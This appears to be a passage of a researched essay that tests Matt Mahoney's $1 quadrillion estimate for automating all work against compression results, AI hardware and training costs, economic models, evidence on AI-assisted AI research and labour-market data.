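In the sequence gzip, ppmd, zpaq, paq8hp12any and nncp, each program takes roughly six to nine times as long as the one before. The successive steps save 139, 42, 10 and 25 million bytes. A strict logarithmic law would make these savings about equal, so the fit is loose, although more computing keeps helping. The comparison is rough because people ran these programs on different machines. Nncp also used a graphics card, which does many more operations a second than an ordinary processor.

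Better methods also improve compression. The first version of cmix, from 2014, compressed the text to 128.9 million bytes. Ten years later, version 21 took about 3.4 times as long and saved another 21 million bytes, more than one would expect from the table for that much extra time.

Nncp has led since 2021, and its current version dates from October 2023, but this does not mean that text prediction has stalled. The decompressor's size counts towards the score, so an entrant can't use a large model already trained on the rest of the internet. Tsai (2026) used existing language models to compress the same gigabyte to 8.5% of its size, or 0.68 bits per character. When the model's size was counted, the best result was about 18%, far worse than nncp's 10.7%. Part of the language models' advantage is probably memorization, since Wikipedia is in most models' training data. The rest fits the knowledge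 premise, because a model trained on a wide range of text needs less information to predict what comes next.

Borovica-Gajic and Kipf (2026) say that running cost is now often a bigger problem than prediction quality for compressors built on language models. They made one almost 19 times faster than an earlier version by improving the engineering around the model, a speedup that a count of operations alone would not show.

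Researchers have since followed the trend well beyond the range Mahoney tested. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that prediction error falls as a small power of the computing used in training. With their exponent of about 0.05, ten times the computing cuts the error by about 11%. Over a short range, this curve looks much like a logarithm. Mahoney was right that improvement would need ever larger multiples of computing, but developers have been able to afford them for longer than his tests could have shown.

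Mahoney's memory target of 10^13 bits looks reasonable today. Kimi K2, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released for anyone to download in July 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, they take up 8 × 10^12 bits, just under his target.

Mahoney's target for operations looks much too high. Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its parameters for any one token, with about two operations for each parameter. At about four characters per token, that comes to 1.6 × 10^10 operations per character. Mahoney's figure is about 6,000 times higher. His compression programs learn as they predict, so training is arguably the fairer comparison, but training takes only about three times as many operations per character. However, Kimi K2 can't do everything a person can with language, and newer models often generate long hidden reasoning before they answer, which multiplies the operations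 needed for each visible character.

The difference greatly affects the cost of hardware. At 15 characters a second, Mahoney's target requires 1.5 × 10^15 operations a second for each worker. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip widely used since 2022, performs about 10^15 a second at best and has sold for around $30,000. Equipping 3.6 billion machine workers would cost about $160 trillion, which fits Mahoney's view that computing is a large expense but knowledge is a larger one. At Kimi K2's rate, enough H100s for all of them would cost about $26 billion. If the model wrote 100 characters of reasoning for every character of its answer, and the chips ran at a tenth of their top speed, the cost would rise to $26 trillion.

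## How does the estimate compare with what AI has cost and done?

News about the cost of AI usually concerns either the training of one model or the industry's yearly spending. Mahoney's $1 quadrillion estimate is for something much larger, the automation of all paid work. Comparing the estimate with those smaller figures shows how much more people would have to spend if he is right, but it can't confirm or refute the estimate.

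### What AI has cost so far

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train. The training took the equivalent of 246 million hours on one H100 chip. $1 quadrillion would pay for about two million such training runs.

The record cost of a training run has grown about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI data up to July 2026. An older Epoch AI study projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. It also found that pay for research staff made up 29–49% of the cost of developing a model, so the cost of computing alone is well below the total. Companies also run many experiments before they train the model they release. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for less than half of what OpenAI and two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and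 Z.ai, each spent on computing for research.

The industry's total spending is far higher. Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon and Oracle planned to spend more than $700 billion on AI data centres and equipment in 2026, according to Invezz's *Inside Big Tech's $700B AI spend in 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter was $115.8 billion. That month Fortune reported that Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

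| Item | Amount | Share of $1 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|
| Training Grok 4 | $490 million | 0.00005% |
| Anthropic's computing, third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion | 0.001% |
| One-gigawatt data centre | $38 billion | 0.004% |
| Nvidia's revenue in one quarter | $115.8 billion | 0.01% |
| Five companies' planned AI investment in 2026 | over $700 billion | 0.07% |
| Anthropic's future commitments | about $895 billion | 0.09% |

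Adding these amounts together would count much of the money more than once. When a cloud company buys Nvidia's chips, the price is part of both the cloud company's investment and Nvidia's revenue. If the cloud company then rents the chips to Anthropic, the rent is part of Anthropic's commitments.

A generous upper limit on past investment avoids this problem. Suppose the five companies had spent $700 billion on AI every year from 2013 to 2026, which is far more than they did. The total would be just under $10 trillion, or about 1% of Mahoney's figure.

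At $700 billion a year, spending $1 quadrillion would take about 1,400 years. If the spending grew by 50% a year, it would take less than 17 years, but in the fourteenth year the companies would have to spend more than the world now produces in a year. They already lack the cash for such growth. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that in the third quarter their investment would begin to exceed the cash coming in from their businesses.

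### Do economic models give a similar total?

In Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, companies spend on computing and research, which lets AI do a larger share of the world's tasks. This raises output, and companies invest part of the gain in more AI. The model assumes that enough computing will eventually automate every task, and it doesn't include a separate cost for collecting what people know.

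Under some settings, the GATE model produces economic growth of about 30% a year. If that began now, world output would rise from $120 trillion to nearly $1 quadrillion in eight years. If a quarter of output went into AI each year, total spending would reach $1 quadrillion in a little over nine years. The world could then afford Mahoney's sum, but nothing in the model implies that automation requires it. Investors in GATE spend so much because the returns are high.

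In a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, AI can do all the work essential to growth, and computing power keeps increasing. Employers won't pay a person more than it costs to have a computer do the same job. People still work and on average earn more than before AGI, but almost all income eventually goes to the owners of computing power.

Mahoney's own figures show how low that limit could be. Meeting his target for operations would take about one and a half H100s per worker, which would cost $45,000. His memory target would take about sixteen H100s, but those are fast enough to run about ten machine workers, which could share one copy of the same model. Over five years of constant use, $45,000 per worker is about $1 an hour before electricity. The world's 3.6 billion workers put in roughly 7.2 trillion hours a year, so replacing them would cost about $7 trillion a year. At that rate,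 spending $1 quadrillion would take about 140 years. If every machine worker needed its own copy of the model, the cost would be about eleven times higher, and spending $1 quadrillion would take about 13 years.

Epoch AI thinks wages could fall below what people need to live on. If they did, collecting knowledge would also get cheaper, because its price depends on what people charge for their time. To reach $1 quadrillion, Mahoney assumes that billions of people will keep earning today's wages while machines learn to replace them.

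A more direct check is how much work the hardware now on order could do. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They estimate that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on today's best models. Running day and night, those agents would work 0.3 trillion to 1.5 trillion hours a year, or 4% to 21% of the hours people work. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper limit with cheap models at nearly 2 billion agents, which would work more than twice as many hours as all the world's workers.

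If the chips and their data centres cost $3 trillion altogether, enough hardware to match every human working hour would cost between $14 trillion and $75 trillion, at most 7.5% of Mahoney's total. This assumes that an agent gets as much done in an hour as a person does. In fact, an agent can write a program in an hour that would take a person days, but it can't do some other jobs at all, such as mopping a floor.

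Computing is also getting cheaper to use. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a fixed score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Existing hardware also does more. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew nearly twice as much as raw computing power did.

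Total spending has still risen, because companies keep moving to better models and using them more. Anthropic's spending on computing went from $433 million in 2023 to a rate of almost $40 billion a year. Cheaper computing also doesn't directly reduce the largest item in Mahoney's estimate, the cost of collecting knowledge from people, because people don't talk any faster than they did in 2013. If most of that knowledge has to come from people one at a time, the models above leave out most of the cost.

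### Can AI speed up its own development?

A cost of $1 quadrillion implies that full automation will take decades. If the world spent 10% of its output on automation, and output grew by 3% a year, spending would take about 42 years to reach that total. AI that improved itself could shorten this by finding cheaper methods.

Many investors are counting on that. In August 2026 Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called recursive self-improvement the central reason for the industry's spending, according to Bao Yilong of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Sekhon admitted that AI's revenue did not yet justify the spending, and that the technology was still far from a model that could redesign itself completely.

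Mahoney has argued since 2008 that an AI cut off from the world can gain very little by rewriting itself. Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* sets out the argument. A goal gives every possible output a score. Program P1 writes P2, which scores higher on the same goal, then P2 writes P3, and so on. Mahoney proved that the algorithmic complexity of the nth program, meaning the length of the shortest description from which a computer could reproduce it, grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

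Anyone who has P1 and the number n can run P1, then run the program it writes, and continue until the nth program appears. P1 and n therefore fully describe the nth program, and writing n takes only about log2(n) bits. A billion rounds of improvement add about 30 bits, as much information as 30 characters of English at Mahoney's rate of 1 bit per character.

However, a program can become far more capable without becoming more complex in this sense. *Complexity and Intelligence* gives the example of organisms that evolve in a simulated tournament. The tournament's rules determine the winner, so the winner is no more complex than the rules, however well it fights. Making millions of random changes to it would greatly increase its complexity and probably ruin it. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules of chess, played against itself and within hours surpassed one of the strongest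 chess programs in the world. The rules, the training program and the random numbers it used determined the result, so AlphaZero had learned almost nothing by Mahoney's measure.

The proof does hold for facts that nobody can deduce. An AI can't work out by thinking alone how a coin landed in another room, or which of a nurse's patients hides pills. Someone has to look, and Mahoney's estimate is mostly about the cost of looking.

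Mahoney defined self-improvement narrowly from the start. In a June 2008 mailing-list post, *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) excluded programs that receive outside information on how to improve. That September he posted a draft of the proof to the same list, with what he called a "rather trivial" program that improved itself. In *A model of RSI*, Denis (2008) objected that a program gains no real advantage by rewriting itself, because there is no basic difference between a program and its data. Mahoney agreed that under his definitions a self-improving program was no different from any program that would do better with more time. He wanted a better definition, and said he would not count machine learning, education or economic development, because they all use outside information.

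He has since described the result in two ways that sound contradictory. Around 2018 he told the AGI mailing list that he had shown self-improvement in a closed environment to be "impossible". In the 2025 essay he recalls showing that "even very simple programs can recursively self improve". The two statements are consistent if he means that a closed program can keep raising its score but gains almost no new information.

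The paper *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026) also studies a closed case, in which the share of outside information in a model's training shrinks towards zero. AI companies are not in that position, because they collect new data, hire experts and buy more chips. Josh Hall, whose work Yampolskiy discusses, suggested that an AI would do better to earn money and buy improved hardware than to compete with a company like Intel at designing it. AI companies now do much the same when they spend revenue from their models on computing.

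Even research done entirely on computers can be useful without adding information in Mahoney's sense. If a company tests a new training method on data it already has, the code and the data determine the result in advance, but the company still has to run the test to learn it. Such tests are a large part of its research spending. The proof therefore can't be used to estimate how fast AI can improve AI research, and people have to measure that instead.

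METR (2026), which evaluates the risks of advanced AI, notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any AI help in improving AI, while others reserve it for a strong effect. In a November 2026 assessment based on Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

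In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks given to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. In about four days, that adds up to $10,000, which Mahoney gave in 2008 as the average yearly wage.

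Google DeepMind is the main counterexample. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, so Google's account is not entirely consistent.

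The evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI makes it less likely that automation will come slowly to every kind of work. Faster research should lead to earlier automation of work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, but it helps less with jobs that need local knowledge or robots.

### Has AI affected jobs?

Broad statistics supported Mahoney's claim in December 2025 that AI had yet to dent the job market. The Budget Lab at Yale had reported in October that the mix of occupations in the United States was changing only slightly faster than in earlier periods of new technology. Young workers were a possible exception. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to show that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to that of workers in less exposed jobs. There was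 no such decline among older workers in the same occupations, which suggests that employers were hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing experienced staff.

AI's abilities have improved a great deal since then. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects, such as design and data work, to a standard a client would accept. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. A year later the best completed 20%, according to a Deutsche Bank report described by Zhang Yaqi (2026), also of Wallstreetcn. The index includes only work that a person could do at a computer.

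Employment may also be a poor measure of automation. In Restrepo's model, people keep their jobs even after machines can do all the essential work, but the distribution of income changes. OpenAI's researchers hand many of their tasks to agents and are still employed. Tracking workers' share of world income, now about half, would be a better test of Mahoney's claim.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), give another reason why jobs could change slowly. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. A hospital that buys a capable system, for example, still has to decide who is responsible for its mistakes, retrain its staff and satisfy regulators. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and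 its performance on open-ended ones.

Old commitments can delay even a clearly cheaper technology. The Deutsche Bank report cites Pakistan, where long-term contracts require payment for 3.6 gigawatts of power stations that burn imported coal. Rooftop solar has cut the use of those stations to below 20%, but the payments continue. The bank expects regulation to protect existing firms in banking, medicine and defence for some time.

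Automation could take the decades that Mahoney expects even if it costs far less than $1 quadrillion, because organisations may be slow to adopt it. His remark about the job market is therefore weak evidence for his cost estimate, since cheap automation that is adopted slowly would be just as likely to leave the job market little changed.

But reorganising work costs money, and counting it would bring the total closer to Mahoney's. Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang, in *Intangible Assets* (2002), found that investors valued each dollar of computers in large American companies at roughly $10. They attributed most of the difference to the new skills and ways of working that companies had built around the machines. If every dollar of AI hardware needed another $9 of such changes, the $14 trillion to $75 trillion of hardware would need $130 trillion to $670 trillion of reorganisation. That ratio comes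 from a time when computers were a small part of what companies owned, and it would probably be much lower for agents that can do some of the reorganising themselves.
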